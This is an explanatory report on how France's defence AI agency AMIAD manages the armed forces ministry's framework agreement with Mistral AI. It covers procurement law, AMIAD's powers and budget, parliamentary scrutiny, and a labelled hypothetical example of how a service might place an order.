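# How France's defence AI agency AMIAD manages the armed forces ministry's agreement with Mistral AI

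## What did the French armed forces ministry and Mistral AI agree?

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces has a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French company that develops large language models. These are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write, summarise, translate and answer questions. A framework agreement is a public contract that sets terms in advance for later individual purchases. The ministry notified the company of the agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. It allows the armed forces, the rest of the ministry and some public bodies attached to it to use Mistral's models, software and services. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, manages the agreement.

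Neither party has published the contract. The public knows about it from the ministry's announcement, a few short statements by Mistral and press coverage of both. These sources cover the deal's purpose much better than its commercial terms.

### The parties

The ministry (since late 2025 the Ministry of the Armed Forces and Veterans) contains many organisations that buy and run their own technology. French official texts call them "armed forces, directorates and services". They include the army, the navy, the air and space force, and the Directorate General of Armaments (DGA), which buys most French weapons. AI had spread through these organisations well before the Mistral agreement. In its February 2025 press kit, *L'IA ENJEUX DE DÉFENSE*, the ministry counted more than 400 uses of AI, some only ideas and others systems that units already operated. It wanted to develop the promising ones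 faster and spread them across the ministry.

That job fell to the Ministerial Agency for Defence Artificial Intelligence (AMIAD), a ministry service that has operated since 1 May 2024. AMIAD develops and deploys AI for the armed forces and reports directly to the minister. It has its own purchasing team, for which the ministry advertised a post in *Acheteur marchés publics F/H*.

Mistral AI is based in Paris and sells to companies and governments. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) put its valuation at $14 billion in January 2026 and said its customers and partners included the bank HSBC, the German defence company Helsing and a science agency of Singapore's home affairs ministry. President Emmanuel Macron has presented the company as a leader of French innovation, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026). RSIS (2026), a school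 of international studies in Singapore, noted that France, like other countries, has adopted language models for defence, but has favoured Mistral's over those of foreign companies.

Mistral releases model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers, under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and run them. The ministry therefore needed no contract to experiment with Mistral's open models on its own computers. A contract can also provide finished software, any models that Mistral does not release openly, support, and the time of the people who built the models.

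### Framework agreements, orders and notification

French public buyers use framework agreements when they expect to need something but cannot yet specify how much, when or in what exact form. GIP Maximilien's *Lexique* (2025), a glossary for public purchasers, defines a framework agreement as a contract that sets the rules for a later order, such as price, delivery time and the goods or services, to meet a future need. The legal definition, in French Business Law's *Article L2125-1*, describes it as a way to preselect one or more suppliers. The buyer settles whom it can buy from and on what conditions when it signs the agreement, and spends money when it places an order.

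If the framework agreement already fixes all the terms, the buyer issues a purchase order. If some terms remain open, the buyer and the supplier settle them in a further contract. French Business Law's *Article R2162-14 of the French Public procurement code* provides that the buyer issues purchase orders without new negotiation or competition. This makes a framework agreement practical, because the slow part of public purchasing happens once, at the start, and a user with a new need a year later can skip it.

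The armed forces ministry's announcement about Mistral, as the press reported it, gave no quantities, such as the number of users, licences, models or days of engineering work. The award alone is therefore no evidence that any particular unit has received anything. By contrast, when the ministry bought small quadcopter drones in the summer of 2025, it announced an order for 1,000 of them, to be delivered before the end of the year, with priority for units due to take part in a large exercise called ORION 2026. An outsider could work out from this what the army would receive and roughly when.

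Accounts of the deal also refer to notification, in which a French public buyer formally tells the winning company that the contract is concluded. Bloch (2023), in *Contract notification and award notice*, explains that the buyer sends the company a copy of the contract, which starts the period of performance and prevents the company from backing out. Bloch distinguishes this from the award notice, which informs everyone else. According to French Business Law's *Article R2182-4 of the French Public procurement code*, a contract takes effect on the day the company receives the notification. If that rule applies to the Mistral agreement, the agreement had been in force for about three weeks when the public first heard of it.

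The provisions on framework agreements, purchase orders and notification described here come from the general rules of the French procurement code, which has a separate book for defence and security contracts. The ministry has not disclosed which set of rules it used for Mistral. A contract for office software and a contract for military systems could come under different rules, and this one might plausibly cover both. The general rules show how such agreements normally work in France, but they are not evidence of what this one contains.

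### From the 2025 memorandum to the framework agreement

The ministry and Mistral signed a first, looser agreement nine months before the award. On 4 March 2025 Sébastien Lecornu, then minister of the armed forces, opened AMIAD's new research centre on the campus of the École polytechnique, an engineering school at Palaiseau, south of Paris. There, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, signed a memorandum with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist. The ministry's press release of that day, *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), is the fullest official account of what the two sides wanted from each other.

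The release sets out two strands. The first is joint research, on four themes:

- multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text
- robotics
- automation
- embedded models, which run on a device such as a vehicle or a drone and do not need a connection to a distant data centre

The second strand is to industrialise certain products for French defence, which means turning something that works in a laboratory or a civilian market into a version that the armed forces can install, maintain and rely on. The ministry justified both strands on grounds of technological sovereignty, the ability to use and develop a technology without depending on another country.

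The 2025 memorandum only prepared for a partnership. The ministry described a "strategic rapprochement" and a "future partnership" but gave no budget, delivery date or list of users for either. The only sum in the release was €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique, which was unrelated to Mistral. On the public record, the memorandum gave no military service a right to obtain anything from the company.

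The ministry's release of 8 January 2026 dates the notification of the framework agreement to 16 December 2025, according to *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, an article in the defence trade publication Army Recognition. *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*, a market research note from Sacra, also attributes this date to the ministry, so it isn't independent confirmation. Many reports date the deal to January because the ministry made it public then. Marchandon's Reuters dispatch of 8 January, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, presents the deal as building on the cooperation of March 2025.

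The memorandum committed AMIAD and Mistral to explore subjects together, most of them in research. The framework agreement, as far as the reports describe it, is instead about use, and lets a large set of organisations obtain Mistral's existing products, with adaptations. None of the January 2026 press accounts lists robotics or embedded models as part of the agreement.

Mistral's marketing still includes the research strand. In April 2026, four months after the notification, Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) described the collaboration in almost the same words as the ministry's March 2025 release, with the same research themes followed by the industrialisation of products. The page does not mention the framework agreement. Public sources do not establish whether joint research continues under the memorandum, separately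 from the purchases, or whether the company only reused an old description.

Two other deals are easy to confuse with this one. In late 2025 France and Germany announced plans for a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration between 2026 and 2030. TechRepublic covered it in the same article as the military award, but it is a separate, civilian project. The ministry also lists the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, among the bodies that may use its agreement, but the CEA has its own contract with Mistral, which it renewed in June (CEA, 2026).

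### What the agreement offers, and to whom

The core of the agreement, according to Marchandon's report of the ministry's announcement, is the right to use "AI models, software, and services developed by Mistral AI". A model on its own is a component that the ministry's engineers would have to build into something. Software means a finished tool, such as a chat assistant that a staff officer can use. Services are work that Mistral's staff do for the customer, and the news site DefenseMirror reported in *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) that users will have access to the company's teams of scientists and engineers.

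Mistral also undertook to fine-tune its models on defence data, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A general model has learned mostly from public text, so it may badly handle military abbreviations, the layout of an intelligence summary or the part numbers in a maintenance log. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that it handles such material better while keeping most of its general ability. Mistral said in a LinkedIn statement, quoted by Marchandon, that it would fine-tune the models to provide specific solutions for operational needs. DefenseMirror reported that Mistral would develop customised applications on this basis and deploy them at scale.

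Fine-tuning on defence data is the clearest difference between this deal and an ordinary software licence. The ministry has to supply the data, some of which will be sensitive, and a fine-tuned model can retain traces of its training data. In its statement, Mistral did not say who would own the fine-tuned versions or whether it could keep anything it learned in making them, but it did say that its products would run on France's own infrastructure.

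Some accounts list the agreement's contents in more detail. Army Recognition, for example, describes a package of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), assistants, tools for extracting text and tables from documents, and custom software agents, all of which the customer can install on its own premises or in a private cloud. This list closely follows Mistral's commercial catalogue. The article acknowledges that it inferred likely army uses, such as translating manuals or searching maintenance libraries, from that catalogue and the deal's wide scope. The catalogue shows what Mistral could supply, but it is not known whether the ministry negotiated access to all of it or only some.

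The reports agree that the ministry's armed forces, directorates and services may use the agreement, as may affiliated public bodies, which are legally separate but supervised by the ministry. The reports name three of these bodies: the CEA; ONERA, the national aerospace research office; and SHOM, the navy's hydrographic and oceanographic service. Marchandon introduces the three with "such as", so they look like examples, and no complete list is public.

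Most accounts also give AMIAD the leading role. Marchandon wrote that the agency would oversee the agreement, and Army Recognition wrote that it would steer it. Neither explained what this involves, such as whether AMIAD must approve each order or only sets general conditions. Rondepierre, quoted in the Reuters dispatch, said that integrating Mistral's most advanced products would "prepare the armed forces for future challenges".

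### What the ministry has not disclosed

The ministry chose not to give a value for the agreement, although the values of military AI contracts are sometimes published. In the same month, Airbus (2025) announced a comparable €50 million framework contract to build AI into the French forces' weapons, communication and cybersecurity systems, starting with the Spationav maritime surveillance system. The DGA awarded that contract, and AMIAD also works on it. The only other figure for comparison is the ministry's overall spending on defence AI, which Army Recognition puts at €130 million in the 2024 budget. Neither figure is enough to estimate the value of the Mistral agreement. Even a published value would probably have been a maximum, since spending under a framework agreement depends on later orders.

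How the ministry chose Mistral is also unknown. For defence and security contracts, French Business Law's *Article L2320-1 of the French Public procurement code* allows three routes, depending on the contract's value, subject and circumstances: an award without prior advertising or competition, a procedure adapted by the buyer, or a formal procedure with fixed steps. Any of the three could have led to this contract. The ministry does publish which procedure it used for other purchases. TED's *LA REALISATION DE PRESTATIONS DE CONSEIL AU PROFIT DES ORGANISMES ET SERVICES*, a notice in the European Union's online journal of public tenders, describes a consultancy framework agreement that the ministry opened to all bidders. That agreement, like Mistral's, serves both the ministry and its public establishments.

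The ministry may have awarded the contract directly to Mistral, which would fit the memorandum of March 2025 and the stated aim of sovereignty, but this is a guess. France now treats defence AI as an essential security interest, a status under EU law that lets a state depart from the ordinary procurement rules. The ministry announced this on 19 June 2026, in a release reproduced in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Mistral had already held its contract for six months by then, so the announcement does not explain how the contract was awarded.

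The public statements also do not cover who may sign an order, what Mistral charges, whether the ministry promised to buy a minimum amount, or whether a service that wants a language model must now use Mistral's. French public buyers often assume that a framework agreement requires them to buy only from the supplier that holds it, but a report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, calls the existence of such a principle contestable and supports a bill to clarify that buyers may use other suppliers.

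Duration is the only commercial term for which a figure has been reported. Army Recognition calls the deal a three-year contract. It cites the ministry's release for the date of notification and for AMIAD's role, but gives no source for the three years. Neither Marchandon's report of the announcement nor Mistral's own page gives a duration. Three years would be an unremarkable length for such a contract and the figure may well be right, but it comes from a single trade publication and has no official confirmation.

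Under French Business Law's *Article R2162-5 of the French Public procurement code*, a buyer can place orders only while the framework agreement is valid, and may not use long-running orders to postpone the next round of competition indefinitely. If the agreement does last three years and this general rule applies, the ministry's services have until about mid-December 2028 to place orders with Mistral.

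## What powers does AMIAD have, and to whom does it answer?

The ministry put AMIAD in charge of the Mistral agreement without publishing what that role involves. The agency's general powers are public. They come from a decree and an internal instruction, both from 2024, more than a year before the agreement. These texts cover all of AMIAD's work and establish what its director may sign and to whom he answers. How the ministry applied them to the Mistral agreement mostly has to be inferred.

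### Why the ministry created a single agency

When Bertrand Rondepierre took up his post in February 2024, the ministry already had about 400 uses of AI, he told deputies at a hearing a year later (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). The problem was getting them into service and stopping different offices from building the same thing. The deputy Le Hénanff, who focused on AI in her review of part of the 2025 defence budget for the Assemblée's defence committee, found that several services had launched similar projects (*Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*, 2024). Some overlapped with ARTEMIS.IA, a ministry programme for storing and processing very large amounts of data. Until 2024, a coordination cell in the Defence Innovation Agency, another ministry body, tracked AI projects. AMIAD took over its work.

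The ministry had had an AI roadmap since 2018, but Le Hénanff traces the decision to create an agency to the shock of ChatGPT. Before creating the agency, the ministry adopted a new strategy, formally set out in a ministerial instruction of 18 January 2024. Le Hénanff dates the strategy's presentation to February, while the senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) date its publication to March in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*. In its press kit of early 2025, the Ministère des Armées summed up the strategy's priorities as better coordination of existing projects, more thought about future uses and a faster move from trials to wide use.

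Armed forces minister Sébastien Lecornu announced AMIAD to students of the École polytechnique on 8 March 2024 (*Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des armées*, 2024). He compared it with the atomic energy commission, now the CEA, which General de Gaulle founded in 1945 and which Lecornu credited with starting France's nuclear deterrence policy. AMIAD's task would be to let France master AI without depending on other powers. Lecornu promised it the means to recruit 300 French engineers and doctoral researchers.

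The comparison with the CEA describes AMIAD's ambition rather than its legal form. Unlike the CEA, which signs its own contracts, AMIAD is part of the ministry, so the French state is the buyer in any purchase it makes. In the same speech, Lecornu told the students that the agency would meet some of the forces' needs alone but would have to develop other products with companies. A contract with a supplier like Mistral was therefore compatible with the plan from the start.

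### Legal basis and organisation

Decree 2024-376 of 23 April 2024 created AMIAD as a "service with national competence", the French administrative term for a ministry service whose tasks cover the whole country. Le Hénanff lists six missions:

- carrying out the ministry's AI policy
- running ministry-wide AI projects
- acting as technical authority
- promoting defence AI inside and outside the ministry
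- conducting and coordinating academic research
- setting up partnerships with public and private bodies

AMIAD's slides for a July 2024 conference, *Journée IA et Défense* (2024), give the "short version" of its mission as putting AI into production.

The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle*, which Rondepierre issued on 4 September 2024, sets out AMIAD's internal organisation. The agency has three sites. Its management, general secretariat and technical staff work at the main site in Bruz, near Rennes, on the grounds of DGA Maîtrise de l'information, the DGA's technical centre for information systems. The research unit is at Palaiseau, and the agency has another office at Balard, the ministry's headquarters in Paris. In June 2026 the minister, Catherine Vautrin, opened a new building for the agency at Bruz, according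 to a ministry text in AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*.

Below the director, the agency has five sub-directorates (including the general secretariat) and the research unit. Several of these have tasks relevant to a contract with an outside supplier.

| Part of AMIAD | Main work | Tasks that bear on a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Products and use cases | Defines AMIAD's products together with the forces, the DGA and the administration | Checks that products and services fit users' needs |
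| Project management | Takes projects from design to deployment | Coordinates subcontractors, suppliers and integrators |
| Technical | Employs the AI engineers, developers, data specialists and security experts | Assesses other organisations' AI and prepares technical opinions |
| Anticipation | Follows the technology and updates AMIAD's roadmap | Keeps research partnerships in line with the roadmap |
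| General secretariat | Handles finance, purchasing, staff, legal advice and communication | Prepares contracts and organises partnerships with industry |
| Research unit | Carries out and publishes research | Hosts joint teams with outside institutes |

By default, the head of products and use cases is also AMIAD's deputy director. This person deals most with the agency's users and brings the ministry's armed forces, directorates and services together every quarter to coordinate their AI work.

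AMIAD and the forces' own expert centres for data and AI both produce AI for the ministry, which calls this partly central, partly local arrangement hybrid. For joint projects, AMIAD signs working agreements with these centres and with companies.

### The director's powers over a contract

Under the September 2024 instruction, AMIAD's director can sign defence contracts and chairs the committees that deal with them. He is also responsible for AMIAD's "operational unit", the French public finance term for the part of the budget from which an organisation spends. The instruction sets no maximum value for the contracts he may sign, although other rules might.

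The director is also the ministry's technical authority for defence AI, which means he gives its authoritative expert opinion on the technology. The technical sub-director prepares these opinions. Alain Droniou was technical sub-director in October 2026, when Thierry (2026) interviewed him for the French technology site Numerama in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*.

Rondepierre signed the 2025 memorandum, and the instruction may have allowed him to sign the Mistral agreement too, but the ministry has not named the signatory. The instruction covers only "defence contracts", so if the ministry bought from Mistral under the ordinary procurement rules, the signature may have needed a different legal basis.

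These powers are largely concentrated in the director, who can sign the contract, control the money and give the expert opinion on the product. This probably saves time, since a purchase doesn't have to wait for separate authorities to agree. It also means that the ministry's chief judge of Mistral's technology runs the organisation that manages the contract with Mistral, and has reasons to want the contract to succeed. The technical sub-director drafts opinions and the general secretary's staff prepare contracts, but both report to the director.

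The extent of AMIAD's authority over the rest of the ministry is less clear, and official descriptions differ. In its press kit, the ministry wrote that AMIAD "supervises" all projects involving AI and guarantees their coordination. Le Hénanff described a weaker role, in which the agency brings initiatives together and serves as a technical reference but does not dictate how other services conduct their AI work, as long as the ministry's efforts remain consistent overall. Rondepierre gave a similar account to deputies in January 2025. He said he wanted to equip all the forces without reducing their autonomy, and that AMIAD would take on matters common to the whole ministry, such as infrastructure and security accreditation, as well as problems that a single service found especially hard.

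The instruction does not require services to follow AMIAD's technical opinion or to ask its permission before buying AI elsewhere. The Mistral agreement could impose such a requirement on its own users, but that would go beyond the agency's general powers. Le Hénanff thought those powers might prove too weak. She recommended giving AMIAD strong powers to steer the ministry's AI policy, so that it would not become one more agency without any. She also called the division of roles uncertain, since AMIAD has to work alongside at least five other ministry bodies with digital or innovation duties, and reported that this uncertainty worried companies.

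### What the DGA does for AMIAD

AMIAD's purchasing cell works out the agency's contract strategy and runs some procurement procedures itself. The DGA runs others on AMIAD's behalf, and the cell only follows their progress. A separate finance cell works with the DGA's purchasing service, S2A, to track what AMIAD has committed and paid under its contracts. The instruction contains no rule for deciding which purchases go to the DGA, so either organisation could have run the procedure that led to Mistral's selection, even though AMIAD now manages the agreement.

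AMIAD also relies on the DGA, which is the parent employer for its staff and whose centre at Bruz helps with recruitment, security and everyday support. The DGA kept much of the AI funding too. Rondepierre told deputies that the minister had announced €1.8 billion for AI, but that the ministry had decided not to move all of it to AMIAD. Many programmes, including a combat drone, stayed with the DGA under their usual managers. He added that he sometimes ran into reluctance there.

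This limits what AMIAD can do with a model. It can offer a chat assistant to office staff with fairly little outside help, but putting a model into an aircraft or submarine also involves the manufacturer and the state's purchase contract for that system. The DGA has begun to change those contracts. In November 2026, La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* reported a broad review of the DGA's contract clauses, meant to ensure that military systems can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD.

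AMIAD can choose whether to build or buy. Rondepierre described three ways of working to the deputies: make a product in-house, have a partner make it, or make it jointly with a partner, because confidential data cannot circulate freely. He said he has no reason to have his own teams work on a product if a company can supply it on time, at the right quality and price.

### Accountability to the minister

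The director reports on AMIAD's work to an executive committee that the minister chairs. The same committee defines the ministry's AI strategy. It has four other permanent members:

- the chief of the defence staff
- the head of the DGA
- the secretary general for administration
- the director general for digital affairs

Together, these officials lead most of the people who might use Mistral's models and several of the organisations AMIAD depends on for money, staff or computing. The committee is therefore the obvious place to settle disputes over who pays for an order or whose needs come first. Senior officials who might oppose AMIAD can also raise their objections there in front of the minister.

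The Contrôle général des armées, the ministry's inspectorate, is not a permanent member of the committee, but it receives notice of meetings and may send a representative. The instruction gives it no power to approve or block AMIAD's contracts. It could inspect the Mistral agreement only under its general powers over the ministry. The instruction sets no timetable for the committee and does not require it to publish minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has discussed Mistral.

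In the January 2025 hearing, the deputy Aurélien Saintoul asked Rondepierre who gave him orders. Rondepierre answered that he worked under the minister's responsibility and was free to decide what he thought useful in AI. In practice, he said, he consulted the forces, the DGA and the administration, and combined their needs into a roadmap for each field. He called this a balancing act that was working well for the moment.

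This line of authority could change. The ministry was then planning a defence digital commissariat, which would group several of its technology bodies. Rondepierre told the deputies that AMIAD would join it once the agency had finished growing, and that the ministry could start to consider the move from the end of 2026. He expected to remain attached to the minister even then. He saw the commissariat mainly as a supplier of computing, hosting and software, which would free AMIAD to concentrate on AI. The move could put the computers that run Mistral's models under different management without transferring the contract.

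Rondepierre still led AMIAD in October 2026. La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) named him as one of two officials who had won European support for an international defence AI centre in Rennes. The centre is due to open in the summer of 2027. It will help allied countries agree on methods for evaluating and deploying military AI, while AMIAD continues to develop and deploy AI for the French forces, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026).

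### Staff and budget

AMIAD began with existing ministry teams, including about fifty experts who joined from September 2024. Rondepierre said it had 105 people at Bruz on 1 January 2025, and about ten more were due to arrive in the following months. The ministry's press kit gives "more than 100" for the whole agency, so the total including the researchers at Palaiseau may have been slightly higher than 105.

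| Year | Planned staff | Official headcount | Running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No yearly target given | About 50 experts join from September | No figure given |
| 2025 | 200 | 105 on 1 January | About €2 million |
| 2026 | 300 | No figure available | No figure available |

The planned numbers and the 2025 running costs come from Le Hénanff. The target of 300 is also AMIAD's intended permanent size, with 250 people on the technical side and 50 in research. Rondepierre wanted about a tenth of them to be military personnel on postings of two or three years, so that future commanders would know the technology. The latest official headcount available is from January 2025, so it does not show whether AMIAD reached either of its later targets. For the Mistral agreement, AMIAD needs its own engineers to help services install and adapt the models and to judge what the company delivers.

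The €2 million is a small part of what the agency costs. Spread over the 200 people planned for 2025, it is €10,000 each, too little to cover their salaries, let alone a supercomputer. The instruction also distinguishes AMIAD's running budget from the operational unit for which the director is responsible, so the €2 million may not include the cost of a contract. Le Hénanff put the ministry's total spending on AI and data at nearly €2 billion for 2024 to 2030, but this covers several organisations and types of spending.

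The evidence for the 2026 budget shows which programme funds AMIAD, but not how much the agency received. *Amendement n° II-2424* (Rimbert, Laporte and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding €10 million to the line in AMIAD's name, number 67.08 in budget programme 212. Special rapporteur Emeric Salmon described that programme as covering management and shared support functions across the ministry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 022*, 2025). The amendment does not prove that AMIAD's funding increased, and ten days later a Senate document recorded that the Assemblée had rejected the whole budget bill.

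### What Parliament can see

French deputies and senators can question AMIAD's director, send the ministry written questions about the agency's budget and propose changes to its spending. They have done all three, but they have learned little about Mistral's commercial terms.

Almost all the political groups on the Assemblée's defence committee requested the hearing of 29 January 2025. One deputy, Emmanuelle Hoffman, asked for details of the partnership with Mistral. Rondepierre said that the company suited him because it had French roots and internationally recognised skills, and that in return it could show other customers that it worked for the armed forces. He did not want to turn it into a defence company, since that would distract it from its main business. He did not mention a price, a duration or a list of products, but there was little to disclose, since the two sides did not sign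 even a memorandum until five weeks later.

Secrecy also limited what deputies could learn at the hearing, which was open to the press. Rondepierre declined to go into classified work on cyber operations and counter-drone systems, but offered to provide more in another setting. Deputies may therefore know more about AMIAD's projects, and possibly about the Mistral agreement, than the published record shows.

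Written questions have had mixed results. Le Hénanff complained that the ministry was late in answering her July 2024 budget questionnaire and that the delay had affected her report. She blamed the delay mainly on the political situation. She also kept her description of defence AI short because of defence secrecy.

AI spending is hard to follow in the budget documents. AMIAD's budget line is in programme 212, but the ministry planned to pay for its supercomputer from programme 178, which covers the preparation and use of the forces. Research money comes from programme 144, where Le Hénanff found the AI total difficult to assess because it was divided among several objectives. A year later, in their opinion on the same programme, *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*, Allizard and Jourda (2025) regretted that the budget papers did not clearly identify which extra innovation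 projects new money would fund.

These gaps could make an order placed with Mistral hard to trace. If AMIAD pays, the cost may be included in the total for AMIAD's budget line without being listed separately. If the navy or the DGA pays for its own order, the cost may appear under a different programme, with nothing to connect it to Mistral. A member of parliament who wanted to know the total spent on Mistral would probably have to ask the ministry.

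Some deputies have proposed an amendment to the 2026 update of the military programming law that would require the government to report to Parliament every year from 2027 on its spending on "command" AI and on trials of it with the forces. The text published by the Assemblée nationale does not record a vote on the amendment. The report would not cover purely administrative uses, such as an assistant that drafts letters or summarises regulations.

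The Senate returned to military AI in July 2026, seven months after the award, in a report mainly about drones. Le Gleut and colleagues concluded that the forces had begun to change but remained well short of the scale needed. Their summary of the ministry's work so far covers the strategy, the creation of AMIAD, the new supercomputer and a planned experimental robot combat unit, but does not mention the Mistral agreement.

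## How can a military service obtain Mistral's models through AMIAD?

The ministry has not published a procedure for ordering from Mistral. A service that wants one of the company's models probably has to work out with AMIAD what it needs, then have an authorised official place an order under the framework agreement. French procurement law limits the forms this order can take, and AMIAD's internal rules indicate which of its teams would handle the request.

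### Purchase orders and later contracts

Book III of the French public procurement code covers defence and security contracts. Its *Article R2362-2* (French Business Law) keeps the usual choice between purchase orders on fixed terms and later contracts that settle any terms left open.

A purchase order suits a standard product. The ministry and Mistral may have agreed on a price list that includes, for example, a yearly price per user for a chat assistant and a daily rate for an engineer. If so, a service would only have to state how much it wanted, where and by when. The procurement code's defence book adopts the ordinary rule that purchase orders need no new negotiation or competition, according to French Business Law's page *Article R2362-1 of the French Public procurement code*, which also reproduces the articles that follow.

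A later contract suits work that nobody could describe when the framework agreement began, such as fine-tuning a model on one service's maintenance records. The two sides would still have to agree on the data, the price, the timetable and the tests the model must pass. This takes longer than a purchase order and may leave the ministry in a weaker position on price. When several suppliers hold a framework agreement, the buyer can ask them to compete for each later contract, but press reports name only Mistral as a holder of this one.

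An agreement can also combine the two forms. The ministry's consultancy agreement does so, with an estimated value of €17 million before tax, according to its notice in TED (2025). A combination would suit Mistral, which sells both finished software and custom work. In another French state contract, described in a 2026 TED notice, the buyer set aside part for goods and services that it could not define precisely at the start because of technical uncertainty. Such a clause would be useful for AI because a model that a service wants in 2028 may not have existed when the ministry signed. Which of these forms the Mistral agreement uses is not public.

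Framework agreements normally cap the total value of orders. *Recueil commenté de clauses contractuelles-types MDS* (David and Beauchene, 2023), a DGA guide to standard clauses in defence contracts, cites a 2021 decree and an EU court ruling on these caps. The guide covers contracts under Book III and those under Book V, which exempts certain contracts from most of the usual procedures. If the ministry used Book V for Mistral, it had more freedom to write its own ordering rules.

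### Who can place an order

The ministry announced that its services may use Mistral's products, but they may not all be allowed to order them. Under French law (Article R2362-6), only buyers identified for this purpose in the tender notice or another consultation document can place orders or sign later contracts. The ministry has not published any such document for Mistral, so it is not publicly clear whether a naval staff can order directly or has to go through AMIAD.

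AMIAD might place every order, using its own budget or money from the service that made the request. Each service might instead order for itself on terms that AMIAD negotiated. The ministry could also divide the work, with AMIAD ordering what everyone needs and the services ordering the rest. The AMIAD director's authority to sign defence contracts is compatible with all three arrangements.

Other parts of the ministry place their own orders under framework agreements and restrict who may sign them. In August 2025 the general in charge of maintaining the army's land equipment delegated the signing of such orders through SIMMT's *Décision portant délégation de signature en matière de bons de commande* (2025). The more detailed *Décision n° 501125* (2025) from DICOM Guyane, a defence support office in French Guiana, names the officials who may sign and limits their powers separately for purchase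 orders and for contracts, including later contracts under a framework agreement. An official who can order standard software may therefore lack the power to sign for fine-tuning, even with the same supplier.

### Which AMIAD teams handle a request

A service would probably start with AMIAD's products and use cases sub-directorate, whose product leads stay in continuous contact with the armed forces, directorates and services. According to the instruction in the Bulletin officiel des armées, a coordination cell in the same sub-directorate maps the services' AI projects and needs and, separately, the companies that work on defence AI.

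If the navy wants a tool that the army is already testing, the map and the sub-directorate's quarterly meeting with the services can help AMIAD notice before the ministry pays for it twice. The instruction does not describe the meeting as an approval committee, so a service with an urgent need should not have to wait for the next one.

The project management sub-directorate takes over when a product has to go into use. It plans the deployment, monitors deadlines and the quality of what suppliers deliver, and manages risks. These projects range from weapons and intelligence to administration, according to AMIAD's recruitment notice *Responsable conduite de projet IA et data*. After delivery, the products sub-directorate helps users get started and arranges maintenance, security updates and improvements.

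The project management sub-directorate also draws up AMIAD's working agreements with the services' own data and AI centres. According to Chemins de mémoire (2021), the navy's centre dates from March 2020, before AMIAD was created. At first it only prepared data for others to use. An expert quoted there said that naval recordings are of little use without context such as the weather, the type of vessel and whether it was leaving port or refuelling. The centre now also covers AI. A chart in the navy's magazine, Cols bleus (2024), shows that it shares responsibility for governing and protecting the navy's data with the naval staff and the navy's commands. AMIAD would need their help to fine-tune a model on naval documents, because they know what the data mean and who may release them.

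The duties of AMIAD's purchasing and finance cells clearly cover orders the agency places with its own money. The instruction does not explain how either cell would track an order that another service placed and paid for.

### A reconstructed example: a document summariser for the navy

The following example is inferred from the general rules, not taken from a real order. A naval staff receives more reports than its officers can read and wants software to summarise them.

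1. The staff describes the documents, their sensitivity and the number of users. The navy's data and AI centre helps it find out who is responsible for the documents.
2. AMIAD's product team looks for similar projects elsewhere in the ministry. It also checks whether the ministry's own chatbot, which AMIAD delivered in 2024, can already do the job. If it can, nobody needs to order anything.
3. If the chatbot is not good enough, AMIAD compares building a tool with buying one from Mistral.
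4. Suppose it chooses Mistral. The navy provides sample documents and officers to judge the summaries, AMIAD plans the installation, and Mistral supplies the software and technical help.
5. An authorised official issues a purchase order for the standard software. The staff also wants the model to understand naval abbreviations, and the framework agreement in this example has no fixed price for that work, so the ministry and Mistral conclude a later contract.
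6. Mistral delivers. AMIAD and the navy test the tool, and the system receives its security accreditation before officers use it on real documents. An official confirms that the ministry has received what it ordered, and the ministry pays.

These steps could happen in a different order, and the ministry may divide the work differently. In particular, the official in step 5 could belong to AMIAD, the navy or the DGA.

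Each order also uses up part of the agreement's ceiling. The table shows how this works for a hypothetical ceiling of €10 million. All the amounts are invented and give no indication of Mistral's prices.

| Event (invented figures) | Amount | Total ordered | Left under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement starts | €0 | €0 | €10 million |
| Other services place orders | €3 million | €3 million | €7 million |
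| The naval staff orders the summariser | €0.2 million | €3.2 million | €6.8 million |
| The ministry signs a later contract for fine-tuning | €0.3 million | €3.5 million | €6.5 million |
| The navy orders licences for all its staffs | €2 million | €5.5 million | €4.5 million |

Services may still order up to the €4.5 million left at the end, but a service has to find the money for each order in a budget, and may never do so. A service with money to spend cannot order once the others have used up the ceiling. Somebody therefore has to keep a running total of all orders, including small ones, and AMIAD is the obvious candidate because it manages the agreement.

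### How civilian bodies obtain Mistral's models

Two civilian arrangements with Mistral are much better documented publicly than the defence agreement. In one, a central office orders on behalf of a ministry, and in the other, each university orders for itself.

The central office is the interministerial digital directorate (DINUM), which provides digital services across the French government. It had a partnership with Mistral until June 2026 to test the company's proprietary models, whose weights are not public. On 13 November 2025, a month before the armed forces ministry notified Mistral of its own agreement, DINUM and the economy ministry signed a *Convention de délégation de gestion* (management delegation agreement). The economy ministry made up to €129,849.19 available, and DINUM placed the orders under contracts it already held.

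The convention also required DINUM to send the economy ministry a copy of each purchase order, check deliveries and certify that the supplier had done the work. Any money left over would return to the economy ministry's budget programme. In exchange, DINUM promised that before the end of 2025 it would provide a chat assistant based on Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. The economy ministry would record how its staff used the assistant, and the results would guide purchasing decisions from mid-2026.

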